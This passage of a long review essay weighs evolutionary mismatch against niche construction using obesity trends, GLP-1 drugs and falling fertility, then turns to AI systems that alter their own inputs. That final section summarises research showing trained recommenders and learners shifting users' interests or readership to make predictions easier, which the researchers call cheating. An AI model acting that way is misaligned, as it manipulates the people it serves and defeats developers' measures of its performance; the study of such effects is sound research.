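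The United States has the longest series of measurements. The figures below are for people aged 20 to 74 and come from *Prevalence of Overweight, Obesity, and Severe Obesity Among Adults* (Fryar, Afful and Saif, 2026). Severe obesity means a body mass index of 40 or more.

| Survey | Obesity | Severe obesity |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–62 | 13.4% | 0.9% |
| 1976–80 | 15.0% | 1.4% |
| 1988–94 | 23.2% | 3.0% |
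| 1999–2000 | 30.9% | 5.0% |
| 2009–10 | 36.1% | 6.6% |
| 2017–18 | 42.8% | 9.6% |
| 2021–23 | 40.8% | 10.2% |

The latest fall could easily be due to chance, since each of the last two obesity figures has a standard error of about two percentage points. Severe obesity did not fall. Kekatos and Premaratne (2026) report in *US child, teen obesity rates reach record high* that obesity among children and teenagers reached a record high in the same survey. However, Zhou and colleagues found no statistically significant trend among American children over the last decade.

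Newer Gallup polls show adult obesity falling from 39.9% in 2022 to 36.4% in 2026 (Semafor's *GLP-1 use reaches new high in US* (2026)). Gallup asks people for their height and weight instead of measuring them, and people tend to overstate their height and understate their weight (Food Fix's *Is obesity really dropping, as Kennedy claims?*). A constant bias would not produce a falling trend, but measurements still need to confirm the fall. The American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said obesity had dropped 3% "in the last year", but Cuno-Booth (2026), in *Kennedy Distorts Stat in Celebrating Obesity Drop*, found that a fall of about that size had taken several years.

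### Eating more or moving less

People gain fat when they absorb more energy than they use, so obesity could have increased because people eat more, move less, or both. In Maycoba, food shops and labour-saving machines arrived together, so it was hard to tell which mattered more.

*Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky, Luke and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,213 adults from 34 populations, including foragers, herders, farmers and city dwellers. The researchers measured energy use with doubly labelled water, which contains rare heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body only in water, while the oxygen also leaves in carbon dioxide. The difference in how fast the two leave shows how much carbon dioxide a person has produced, and therefore how much energy they have used.

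People in richer populations used more energy in total because they had bigger bodies. After adjusting for body size, McGrosky and colleagues found that total energy use was about 6% lower in the most developed populations than in the least developed, mostly because people used less energy at rest. Energy spent on physical activity did not differ significantly. Hadza foragers used about as much energy for their size as Americans and Norwegians did.

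Men in the richest populations had 12.5 percentage points more body fat than forager men, but the largest difference in energy use between economic groups was associated with a difference of only about one percentage point in body fat. McGrosky and colleagues calculate that lower energy use accounts for roughly a tenth of the extra fat in richer populations, and attribute most of the rest to diet. In the 25 populations with suitable data, people had more body fat where ultra-processed food made up more of the diet.

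Data collected over time are consistent with this comparison. *Doubly labelled water assessment of energy expenditure* reports that the energy people spent on activity did not decline during the decades when obesity increased.

These results suggest that diet is the main cause, but the researchers inferred its role largely from what energy use could not explain. Their calculation would also miss any effect of exercise on appetite. If active people find it easier to match their eating to their needs, inactivity could contribute to obesity without changing total energy use much. Duke University reports that the researchers still want health services to promote both diet and exercise, which has many benefits besides weight control.

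### Trials of ultra-processed food

Ultra-processed food is a category in NOVA, a system that classifies food by how far industry has processed it. The category includes soft drinks, packaged snacks and many ready meals. In 2019, Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health published the first controlled trial to test whether such food makes people eat more.

Hall's team housed ten men and ten women on a hospital research ward for 28 days. The participants spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* reports that the team matched the meals offered for calories, sugar, fibre, salt and the balance of fat, carbohydrate and protein. Ultra-processed food supplied 81.3% of the energy in one diet and none in the other, according to *Ultra-Processed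 Foods and Health Outcomes*.

People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained an average of 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost the same amount on the unprocessed diet (*Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes*). Over two weeks, the extra food came to about 7,100 calories, enough to account for roughly 0.9 kg of fat. The difference in weight change between the diets was 1.8 kg, so some of it was probably water. The trial is still strong evidence that something about the ultra-processed diet caused overeating, because Hall's team assigned the diets at random and controlled all the food.

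Participants rated the two diets equally pleasant, which counts against the explanation that people overeat processed food because it tastes too good, as Yong and Kanazawa's idea of hyperstimulation suggests. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* proposes that people overeat it because they can eat it quickly and each mouthful contains many calories. Hall's team matched the diets for calories per gram only with drinks included, and the solid ultra-processed food had more calories per gram. If fullness depends partly on a meal's bulk and the time it takes to chew, people will take in too many calories from soft, dense food before they feel full. This would still be an evolutionary mismatch, but a different one from the craving for sugar and fat.

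*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* reports a longer trial that found a smaller effect. Researchers in England provided 55 overweight or obese adults with two eight-week diets, both of which followed official advice on healthy eating. People lost 2.06% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1.05% on ultra-processed food. For someone who weighs 90 kg, that is a difference of about 0.9 kg, half the difference Hall found after two weeks. Choosing ultra-processed food that follows dietary advice may therefore avoid much of the harm, although the effect may also have been smaller because people living at home followed their diets less strictly.

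*Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, a review from June 2026, finds that the feeding trials have generally consistent results, but each involved only about 10 to 55 people and lasted no more than eight weeks. These trials can't show how much ultra-processed food contributes to weight gain over twenty years.

### Why obesity is harder to reduce than smoking

A smoker can give up one product permanently. Ultra-processed food, however, supplies 54.3% of American adults' energy, according to *Ultra‐Processed Food Dietary Patterns and Obesity*, and people who avoid it have to find, afford and cook something else. They also have to decide several times a day how much to eat, and few smokers who wanted to quit would find it easy to keep smoking in moderation for the rest of their lives.

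The cause of obesity is also less clear than the cause of lung cancer. Heavy smoking made death from lung cancer about 40 times as likely, and differences in wealth or temperament can't explain an effect that large. In a Spanish study of 8,451 graduates described in *Ultra-Processed Foods and Health Outcomes*, those who ate the most ultra-processed food were only 26% more likely to become overweight than those who ate the least. Other habits could account for a difference of that size. Reasonable researchers already disagree about which features of food are to blame, so food companies don't have to create much doubt about any one product.

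Smoke harms people nearby, which gave governments a reason to restrict smoking even if they thought adults should be free to harm themselves. Overeating does little direct harm to others, though obesity and diabetes in pregnancy can affect the child. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Britain's ban on smoking in pubs did not visibly speed up the decline in smoking.

Price matters more. Governments made cigarettes expensive, whereas *Ultra-Processed Foods and Metabolic Dysfunction* describes how American food became cheaper relative to income from the late 1940s. Zhou and colleagues find that taxes on sugary drinks have slightly but measurably reduced obesity in several places. They consider these taxes a possible exception to a general lack of evidence that any particular policy has curbed obesity in ordinary life. After Britain introduced its levy on soft drinks in 2018,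 obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 was about 8% lower than the earlier trend predicted, but obesity among boys did not clearly change. A small effect is unsurprising, because people can get the same calories from untaxed food. A tax on most calories would work better but would be very hard on the poor.

Food companies can make their products healthier by changing the recipes, whereas cigarette companies could not make a safe cigarette, so public health conflicted directly with their main business. Britain's levy on drinks rises with their sugar content, and manufacturers responded by removing sugar, which helped even customers who did not change their habits. But many food businesses, from farms to restaurants, make more money when people eat more, and American companies have promoted snacking and larger portions.

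The body also resists weight loss. People who lose a lot of weight get hungrier and use less energy, and these changes can last for years. By comparison, most symptoms of nicotine withdrawal fade within weeks, though cravings can return. Resistance to weight loss would have protected people whose food might run out, but it now makes obesity hard to reverse even for those who know what they should eat.

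Governments have mostly responded to obesity with information, the measure that on its own did least to reduce smoking. Zhou and colleagues argue that this approach has increased inequality, because people with more education and money can use the advice more easily. American adults with a university degree have the lowest rate of obesity, according to the CDC's *Obesity and Severe Obesity Prevalence in Adults*. It is too early to conclude that the methods that worked against smoking would fail against obesity, because few countries have tried most of them on food.

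### Drugs that reduce appetite

After a meal, the gut releases a hormone called GLP-1, which makes the stomach empty more slowly and reduces hunger. The hormone breaks down within minutes. GLP-1 drugs imitate it but last much longer, so people can inject semaglutide, sold as Wegovy for weight loss, once a week.

In 2006, Laland and Brown suggested that medication might one day fix the human taste for fat and sugar. The first GLP-1 drug had gone on sale a year earlier as a treatment for diabetes. American regulators approved semaglutide, a later GLP-1 drug, for weight loss in 2021. Its main trial, STEP 1, followed 1,961 adults who injected either the drug or a placebo for 68 weeks and received advice on diet and exercise. Those taking semaglutide lost an average of 14.9% of their weight, compared with 2.4% for those on the placebo.

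Most people have to keep taking semaglutide to keep the weight off, because it suppresses appetite without permanently resetting it. Among the STEP 1 participants whom researchers followed after treatment ended, those who had taken semaglutide regained about two-thirds of their lost weight within a year.

*In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (Witters, 2026) reports that 11% of American adults take GLP-1 drugs for weight loss, up from 3% in 2024, and that 15% have tried them. More than a quarter of those who have tried them have therefore stopped, at least for now.

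Cost is one obstacle. Wegovy's list price was about $1,350 a month when it went on sale in the United States, though prices have since fallen. In October 2025, only 13 states fully covered the drugs for obesity under Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, according to BenefitsPRO (2025). Zhou and colleagues warn that uneven prices may increase inequality between and within countries.

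The drugs could explain much of the fall in Gallup's obesity rate. A fall of 3.5 percentage points would require about a third of current users to have stopped being obese. That is plausible, because a person who loses 15% of their weight is no longer obese if their body mass index started under about 35. Gallup also found in 2025 that obesity had fallen most among people aged 40 to 64, who used the drugs most, and had hardly changed among the youngest and oldest adults.

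This pattern is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the people who took the drugs were the ones who stopped being obese. The decline in Gallup's figures also began when few people were taking the drugs. The measured figures for 2021 to 2023 are too early to help much. They show obesity falling among adults under 40 and rising slightly among those aged 40 to 59, the opposite of what Gallup later found. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

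### A repair to the body or to the environment

Laland and Brown can count GLP-1 drugs as a success for their view. People recognised a harm they had caused, invented a treatment and copied it within a few years, while human genes stayed almost the same. By Laland and Brown's standard, someone who stays healthy on semaglutide is no worse adapted than someone who wears glasses. American obesity began to rise steeply around 1980, so an effective drug took about four decades, roughly as long as the American pellagra epidemic lasted.

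Mismatch theorists can count the same drugs as confirmation of their view. If people overeat because an old appetite now meets unlimited food, a drug that weakens the appetite should make them thinner without any change in the food, and it does. When they stop taking it, the appetite returns and so does most of the weight. The drugs don't change the food supply, and children grow up with the same risk their parents had. People who take the drugs are changing their bodies to suit the environment, which is almost the reverse of niche construction.

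These arguments are compatible because one is about what causes obesity and the other is about how people respond to it. The drugs strengthen the mismatch account, although reducing appetite would make people lose weight whatever had caused them to gain it. They also weaken any claim that the harm must last until genes change. But although 11% of adults take the drugs, often at great expense, more than a third of the population is still obese.

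Data from the next decade could show how far the repair goes, especially if researchers track obesity among people who don't take the drugs. Laland and Brown's view would gain support if:

- measured obesity falls substantially among poor people as well as rich ones, and stays down
- children and untreated adults also become thinner as companies and governments change the food supply
- countries where obesity is now rising learn from others and reach a lower peak than the United States did.

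The mismatch view would gain support if obesity falls only among people taking the drugs, most of them regain weight when they stop, and each generation of children needs treatment at least as often as the last. It would also gain support if obesity keeps accelerating in poorer countries, many of which have already overtaken rich ones. The result could well be mixed, with cheap drugs greatly reducing disease while untreated people stay as heavy as before. That would support Laland and Brown's view of how long the harm lasts, but mismatch theorists' view of how well the environment suits people.

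Even after the next American measurements, researchers may not know how large the recent fall in obesity is. With samples like those of the last two surveys, they can be confident of a change between surveys only if it is about five percentage points or more, and the entire decline Gallup has reported since 2022 is smaller than that.

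## Population growth, fertility and health as tests of adaptation

Laland and Brown judge adaptiveness by reproduction. Most people who die from obesity have already had their children, so Laland and Brown could accept that 40% of American adults are obese and still hold that people are well adapted to modern life. Their main evidence is the enormous growth of the human population since the Pleistocene. In 2006 they expected no decline in the foreseeable future, but birth rates have since fallen so far that, by their own criterion, the evidence is now partly against them.

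### The argument from population growth

Laland and Brown reason that if human traits are largely adaptive, people should leave many surviving offspring and the population should grow. If modern behaviour were largely maladaptive, "globally human numbers should dwindle". They add that the population grew rapidly among people with farming, technology and medicine, not among hunter-gatherers. They see this timing as evidence against mismatch, because it would be odd for a species to start thriving as soon as it left the environment that suited it.

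Population growth is a good argument against the idea that modern life is worse for reproduction than Pleistocene life was, but a weaker argument that people behave adaptively now. It measures absolute fitness, the number of surviving offspring people leave, whereas selection depends on relative fitness, how that number compares with the rest of the population's. Suppose couples average three surviving children but could raise five if they behaved differently. The population would grow by half every generation despite this large adaptive lag.

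Laland and Brown acknowledge the distinction but reply that comparing growth rates gives an estimate of relative fitness, and that modern practices clearly do better than Pleistocene ones. But this compares farmers with foragers, and the relevant comparison for adaptive lag today is between modern people who live differently.

Slow growth doesn't show poor adaptation either. Once a population has filled its habitat, couples must average about two surviving children, however well adapted they are. Pleistocene foragers may have suited their surroundings perfectly and stayed few because the land could feed no more. Farming raised that limit, which is a success for niche construction but is little evidence of whether human minds fit the new conditions.

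### Births since 2006

Demographers measure current fertility by the number of children a woman would have if this year's birth rates applied throughout her life. To replace itself, a population needs each woman to have, on average, one daughter who survives to have children. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so women average one daughter for every 2.05 births. If 98% of girls survive, the replacement rate is 2.05/0.98, or about 2.1. If only 93% survive, it is 2.2.

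The world fertility rate was about 5 births per woman in 1950. It fell to 3.3 in 1990 and 2.3 in 2024, and more than half of all countries are now below the replacement level of 2.1 (United Nations, *WPP2024 Key Messages*, 2024). Two-thirds of people live in countries below replacement (Geruso and Spears, *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, 2026). By 2026, the populations of 64 countries and territories had peaked (Our World in Data, *Which countries have already passed peak population*). The UN expects the world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100 (IISD, *Global population to peak this century*).

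The peak could come much sooner. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that world fertility is probably already below replacement, which they put at about 2.2 births per woman. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that 37 countries recently recorded 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected. However, estimates of the current world rate range from 2.2 to 2.29 (*Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective*, 2025), so it is uncertain whether fertility has fallen below replacement.

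Total population is a slow test of adaptation because a population with many young people keeps growing for decades after its fertility drops below replacement. Migration also hides the effect of low fertility. Laland and Brown cite the fairly stable populations of rich countries as a sign of largely adaptive behaviour, but many of those countries would be shrinking without immigrants. With no migration, the population of the United States would fall by 60 million by 2100.

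Birth rates give an earlier and clearer result. South Korea's fertility rate is about 0.8 children per woman. If it stays there, 100 people will have about 38 children and 15 grandchildren between them. Laland and Brown wrote that meaningfully maladaptive behaviour should produce substantial declines in population, and this decline would be substantial.

They could answer that the world population is still growing, and that even if it halved it would be hundreds of times larger than it was in the Pleistocene. That is true, but it supports the claim that people's behavior over the past 12,000 years was adaptive, not that the way they reproduce today is.

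### Why people have fewer children

Evolutionary researchers have proposed several explanations of low fertility, which Colleran (2016) reviews in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*. The simplest, a pure mismatch explanation, is that people evolved to want sex and status more than any particular number of children. For most of history sex led to children anyway, but contraception separated the two. This can't fully explain low fertility, because couples in many countries cut their fertility largely by withdrawal, before modern contraceptives existed. In sub-Saharan Africa, contraceptive users also often have more children than non-users, since some people use contraception to space births.

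Laland and Brown object that, with some exceptions, researchers have assumed rather than shown that contraception breaks the link between adaptive behaviour and reproduction. Some evidence supports them. *Ecological variation in wealth–fertility relationships in Mongolia* (2024) finds that among women past childbearing age, reproductive success was lowest in the cities but rose with wealth in every region. Comparing rich cities with poor countryside would hide this pattern and make wealth appear to reduce reproductive success.

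Another explanation is that parents have fewer children so that they can invest more in each. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan argues that modern labour markets give parents a large return on educating their children. Because skill and status used to lead to more surviving offspring, people evolved to pursue them and to limit their families accordingly. Now that nearly all children survive, the same strategy leaves fewer descendants. Other researchers think it might still leave more in the long run, because rich, well-educated later generations could have more children.

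In Lawson and Mace's *Optimizing Modern Family Size* (2010), poorer and less educated mothers reported the greatest economic cost from a second child, but wealthier and better-educated mothers found each further child more costly. For example, a rich family may want private lessons for each child, while a poor family relies on the state school however many children it has.

Cost alone does not explain the recent decline in fertility well. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that fertility has fallen most in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. In Singapore, the fertility rate fell from 0.97 in 2024 to 0.87 in 2025 despite earlier marriage and parenthood incentives, and the country has committed nearly S$7 billion to such incentives for 2026. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life as a whole makes it harder to have a third child and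 easier to have none, but this is too broad to test easily. They also point out that small changes in behaviour matter a great deal. If half of women have one child fewer, average fertility drops from 1.8 to 1.3.

Low fertility may also spread by copying. People who spend their twenties studying and competing for jobs have fewer children, but they become the teachers, managers and celebrities whom others imitate. In a model by Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman, parents pass on a taste for education, and educated children learn more from teachers and less from their parents. A preference for small families can then spread quickly. In related models, it spreads even when selection strongly favours large families, provided people learn a lot from their peers and conform only weakly to the old norm.

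These models explain the spread of the preference better than its origin, because they assume that high-status people already have fewer children. They also pose a problem for Laland and Brown, who cite two of them. Schooling is part of the environment that people have built, so the models describe cultural niche construction, but in this case niche construction makes behaviour less adaptive.

### A Swedish test over four generations

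If having few children is adaptive in the long run, people with few children should eventually have as many descendants as people with many. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They studied 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929, and used Swedish registers to trace their descendants up to 2009.

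Growing up in a small family brought social benefits. People from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. The advantages were largest in families that were already well off, and most persisted in weaker form among the cohort's children and grandchildren.

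To measure fitness, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, given their age, sex and existing children. They multiplied that number by the share of genes the descendant had inherited from the original cohort member, then added up the results. For example, a granddaughter expected to have 1.9 more children contributes 0.25 × 1.9, or about 0.48.

People with more children had higher estimated fitness, with a correlation of 0.84. The relationship was nearly linear and did not flatten even among the largest families, yet the average person had only 1.7 children. People who grew up with six or more siblings had slightly higher fitness than people from the smallest families.

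The study covers one part of one country with a generous welfare state, where large families may suffer less than elsewhere. It is also observational, so people who had many children may have been healthier or better supported in ways the researchers could not measure, which would hide some of the harm of having many children. Biologists avoid this problem in birds by moving chicks between nests. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, describe kestrels that raised more chicks when researchers enlarged their broods, but died sooner and left fewer offspring over their lifetimes.

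Still, any hidden disadvantage of having more children would have to be very large to reverse the steep rise in descendants. Even among populations with high child mortality, Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder found only one study in which the women with the most births had fewer surviving children. The Swedes in Goodman's study could almost certainly have left more descendants by having more children. Measured by reproduction, their small families were maladaptive, and Kaplan's explanation for small families is a mismatch explanation.

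### Whether fertility will recover

Laland and Brown's Route 2 should apply to fertility, because selection acts directly on the number of children people have. *Evolution Fertility and the Ageing Population* argues that genes associated with higher fertility will spread and lift rich countries back above replacement, and treats a rise in birth rates at the time as the start of this recovery. The rise did not last. Of the 55 low-fertility countries in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026), 40 later saw a rebound of at least 0.2 births per woman, but fertility in 32 of those 40 has since fallen back below 1.5.

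Geruso and Spears also find that the number of children women have over their lifetimes has not recovered in any country where it has fallen low. Annual birth rates can rise temporarily when women have the same number of children at younger ages, which may be most of what government incentives achieve.

High fertility can also spread through culture, since children of large families may want large families too. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) warn in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that this may not be enough to keep a population growing. Suppose women in a religious community average three children. If 60% of the children stay and follow its customs, the community keeps only 1.8 children per woman and shrinks unless outsiders join. It needs to keep 70% to replace itself. Selection for higher fertility is probably real, but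 nobody knows whether it can outpace cultural changes that keep giving people new reasons to have fewer children.

### Reproduction, health and wellbeing

People have done extremely well as measured by survival. World life expectancy rose from 46.4 years in 1950 to about 73.8 in 2026, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026), while fertility more than halved.

Survival and health can diverge as well. Obesity among American adults has roughly tripled since the early 1960s, but Americans live longer than they did then. Chronic disease has increased partly because fewer people die young. A child who would have died of measles without vaccination, for example, may live long enough to develop heart disease. But longer lives can't explain why more children are obese. Early European farmers grew in number, which Laland and Brown count as evidence of adaptation, but their skeletons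 show signs of poor nutrition.

Wellbeing is also distinct from adaptation in the evolutionary sense. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder note that evolutionary theory predicts that people will sacrifice their own wellbeing, and that of any one child, if having more children leaves them with more descendants. A couple who stop at two children may be happier and richer than their great-grandparents were with eight, yet their behaviour may be less adaptive. Laland and Brown say that people build the world to suit themselves, but the changes people make often improve their lives without increasing their reproductive success.

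### Why selection does little about late disease

A death affects fitness mainly through the children the person would otherwise have had. Suppose a gene variant kills one in a hundred carriers at age ten, before they have had any children. It then lowers carriers' average fitness by 1%. If it kills the same share at forty, when people have typically had about 95% of their children, it lowers their average fitness by only 0.05%.

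If each copy reduces fitness by that amount, selection takes about 220 generations, or 6,200 years, to reduce the earlier-acting variant from 50% to 10%. The later-acting one takes about 4,400 generations, or 123,000 years. A variant that killed every carrier at seventy would have almost no direct effect on how many children carriers had. Some selection against it would remain, because old men can father children and grandparents help to raise grandchildren. But a variant that slightly raised fertility at twenty-five could spread even if it caused heart disease at seventy.

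Much of the disease of old age can therefore be explained without mismatch, because selection never did much to prevent it in any environment. For the same reason, Route 2 is unlikely to do much to reduce most heart disease, lung cancer and late-onset diabetes. People will have to prevent or treat them through culture, however long the diseases persist.

### What the two sides still disagree about

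Some of the dispute arises because the two sides use different measures. A mismatch theorist who cites diabetes at age sixty is judging adaptation by health, while a niche construction theorist who cites a population of eight billion is judging it by population growth, so both can be right. Longman and Shaw claim that industrial life also lowers fitness, partly by harming sperm, but most explanations of low fertility concern how many children people choose to have.

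Judged by reproduction, the mismatch side now has the better case for rich countries. Laland and Brown expected maladaptive behaviour to be the exception and saw no reason to expect less adaptive behaviour in industrial cities than among hunter-gatherers. But below-replacement fertility is now normal in rich countries, and the Swedish evidence suggests that having fewer children does not lead to more descendants in later generations. It remains unclear whether people have small families mainly because they pursue status or because they copy others, and how long the adaptive lag will last.

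If the measure is survival, Laland and Brown are largely right about the past century, though it is unclear how quickly people can repair chronic harms such as obesity. Neither theory has much bearing on wellbeing, because selection doesn't favour happiness for its own sake. Researchers need surveys and experiments to find out whether modern environments make people happier, since population growth isn't a measure of happiness.

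## AI systems that change the data they meet

Training fits a machine-learning system to past conditions, much as natural selection fits organisms to theirs, but it favours whatever scores well on a measure the developers chose. Some AI systems, like people, cause changes that they must then handle.

### How a system changes its own inputs

Developers train a system on a large set of examples, the training data, and then deploy it on new cases. They generally assume that the new cases will resemble the training data. If the new cases differ, researchers call the change a distributional shift, which is much like evolutionary mismatch. For example, a program that learned to predict car crashes from summer driving will meet unfamiliar conditions when it snows.

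Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term auto-induced distributional shift, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. For instance, a news recommender can change who reads the news by promoting inflammatory articles that attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. It can also change what a reader wants. People tend to find a false story more believable after they have seen it, which may make them more interested in similar stories.

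Such shifts can be good, as when drivers heed a collision warning and avoid the crash, which makes the system's prediction false. But some shifts are dangerous. One medical model rated pneumonia as less risky for patients with asthma, but only because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that gave them less care because of the model would have put them in danger.

Developers may score a recommender on how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting its readers better or by changing the readership so that it is easier to predict, and developers can't tell from the score which has happened. Krueger and colleagues call changing the readership a form of cheating, because the developers wanted better predictions of the readers they already had.

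One obvious precaution is to reward the system only for its current prediction. It then gets no reward for making later predictions easier, so it should learn to ignore its effect on them. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this works.

### Tests of short-sighted learners

In the simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each of which averages zero. It is trained to reduce its loss, the square of its error, so its best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round, and so perfectly predictable. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected loss, so a program that minimizes only its current loss should keep predicting zero.

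Another test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting (betraying the other) but both do better if they cooperate. The program plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a whole point in the next round. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, while always defecting averages −0.5. The program passes the test if it defects, because a learner that responds only to its current reward would defect.

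Programs trained by ordinary methods almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which works rather like selective breeding. It trains many copies side by side. After a set number of rounds, it replaces the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20%, randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, and continues training.

Programs often failed when populations were large. Each one still learned only from its current score, but those that happened to make their next round easier scored better, so the procedure copied them. Natural selection can favour nest-building in the same way, without any foresight by the builder.

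Programs sometimes failed even when the procedure compared them after every round, which left no time for cooperation to bring a later benefit. Krueger and colleagues think this is because a program that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperators tend to receive the benefits of earlier cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, can treat this correlation as causation too. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time without any selection among programs. Rewarding only immediate results is therefore not a reliable safeguard.

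Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It runs several copies of the environment and moves every program to a different copy after each round, so a program that makes the next round easier does so for another program. A beaver that had to move to a new stream every day would likewise gain nothing over its neighbours by building a dam. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen in ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with only ten programs.

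### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues next built a simple simulation of a news recommender. At each step a user of some type arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on an article that suits their interests. Seeing the top article always increases that type's interest in its topic. The type's loyalty to the service rises or falls depending on how much the article interested the user, and more loyal types visit more often.

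Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training had caused more change only where accuracy was above about 60%, and less change where accuracy was lower. Apparently a recommender can benefit from changing its users only if it is already fairly good.

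The simulation shows that a different training method can increase these changes in readers even when the developers keep the same measure of success. It can't show that real readers change like this, because the researchers wrote the changes into it. Context swapping did not work well in the simulation, so a remedy that succeeds in a tiny test may fail in a slightly more realistic one.

### Retraining on a moving target

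Developers often respond to a distributional shift by retraining the system on newer data. If the system caused the shift, retraining changes the system, which changes the data again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this process converges. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

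Let θ stand for the model, and let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that results from using it. Its performative risk is its expected loss on those cases:

PR(θ) = E[loss of θ on cases drawn from D(θ)]

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that it produces itself. A stable model may not be optimal, because a different model would produce different data and could have a lower loss on it.

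A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a system makes one prediction, θ, of how many minutes of video people will watch. Its prediction determines what it shows them, so the outcomes have a mean of 10 + 0.5θ and a variance of 100 − θ. With squared error as the loss, the expected loss is the variance plus the square of the average error:

PR(θ) = (100 − θ) + (10 − 0.5θ)²

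| Prediction (θ) | Mean outcome | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 | 15 | 90 | 115 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 85 | 91.25 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 82.5 | 84.06 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 22 | 21 | 78 | 79 |

Retraining sets each new prediction to the latest mean. Starting from 0, the predictions go to 10, 15 and 17.5, and settle at 20, where the prediction equals the mean and the loss is 80. The gap between prediction and mean halves each time, as an adaptive lag does when repair removes half of it and nothing adds to it.

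A system that takes its own influence into account does better by predicting 22, where the slope of PR(θ), −11 + 0.5θ, is zero. This prediction is one minute too high on average, which adds 1 to the loss, but it also makes people more predictable, which subtracts 2. People also watch a minute more than they would if the system predicted 20, and the loss doesn't measure whether this is good for them.

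Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which the chance that a coin lands heads depends partly on the prediction. For one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts a 72.2% chance of heads and is exactly right. The optimal model predicts 75%, which makes the coin less random but overstates the true chance of 72.5%.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, states the condition for retraining to settle at a single stable model:

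ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most that the distribution of outcomes can move when the model changes by one unit. The loss function determines γ, its minimum curvature as the model changes, and β, the most that its slope changes when the data change by one unit. For squared error in the video example, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. It is about 0.5, so retraining converges. If the mean outcome were 10 + 1.5θ instead, the predictions would be 10, 25, 47.5 and keep growing.

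Retraining can settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes problems that meet the condition but in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. This can happen, for instance, when people are least predictable at the point where retraining stops. A developer who checked only for stability would think the system was working well.

The condition also fails in many practical settings. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of doctors who treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. A tiny change in the model can move a patient across the threshold and greatly alter what happens to them. In such cases a single stable model may not exist.

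Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by choosing at random among several models. They prove that some mixture is always stable, meaning that no single model would have done better on the combined data. When high accuracy is required, their method finds such a mixture with far fewer deployments than earlier methods. This helps a company that can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. However, the number of deployments still grows with the number of parameters, and the proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss, so the method offers little help with a language model with billions of parameters. A stable mixture could also be bad for users.

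### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that individuals, institutions and other AI systems adapt to a new AI system. For example, when employers start to screen applications by algorithm, candidates rewrite their CVs and recruiters change their criteria. The argument is plausible, but measuring such effects requires a comparison with people who did not encounter the system.

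*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment that made this comparison on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. It randomly assigned 10% of users to a group whose feeds were more likely to include one of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

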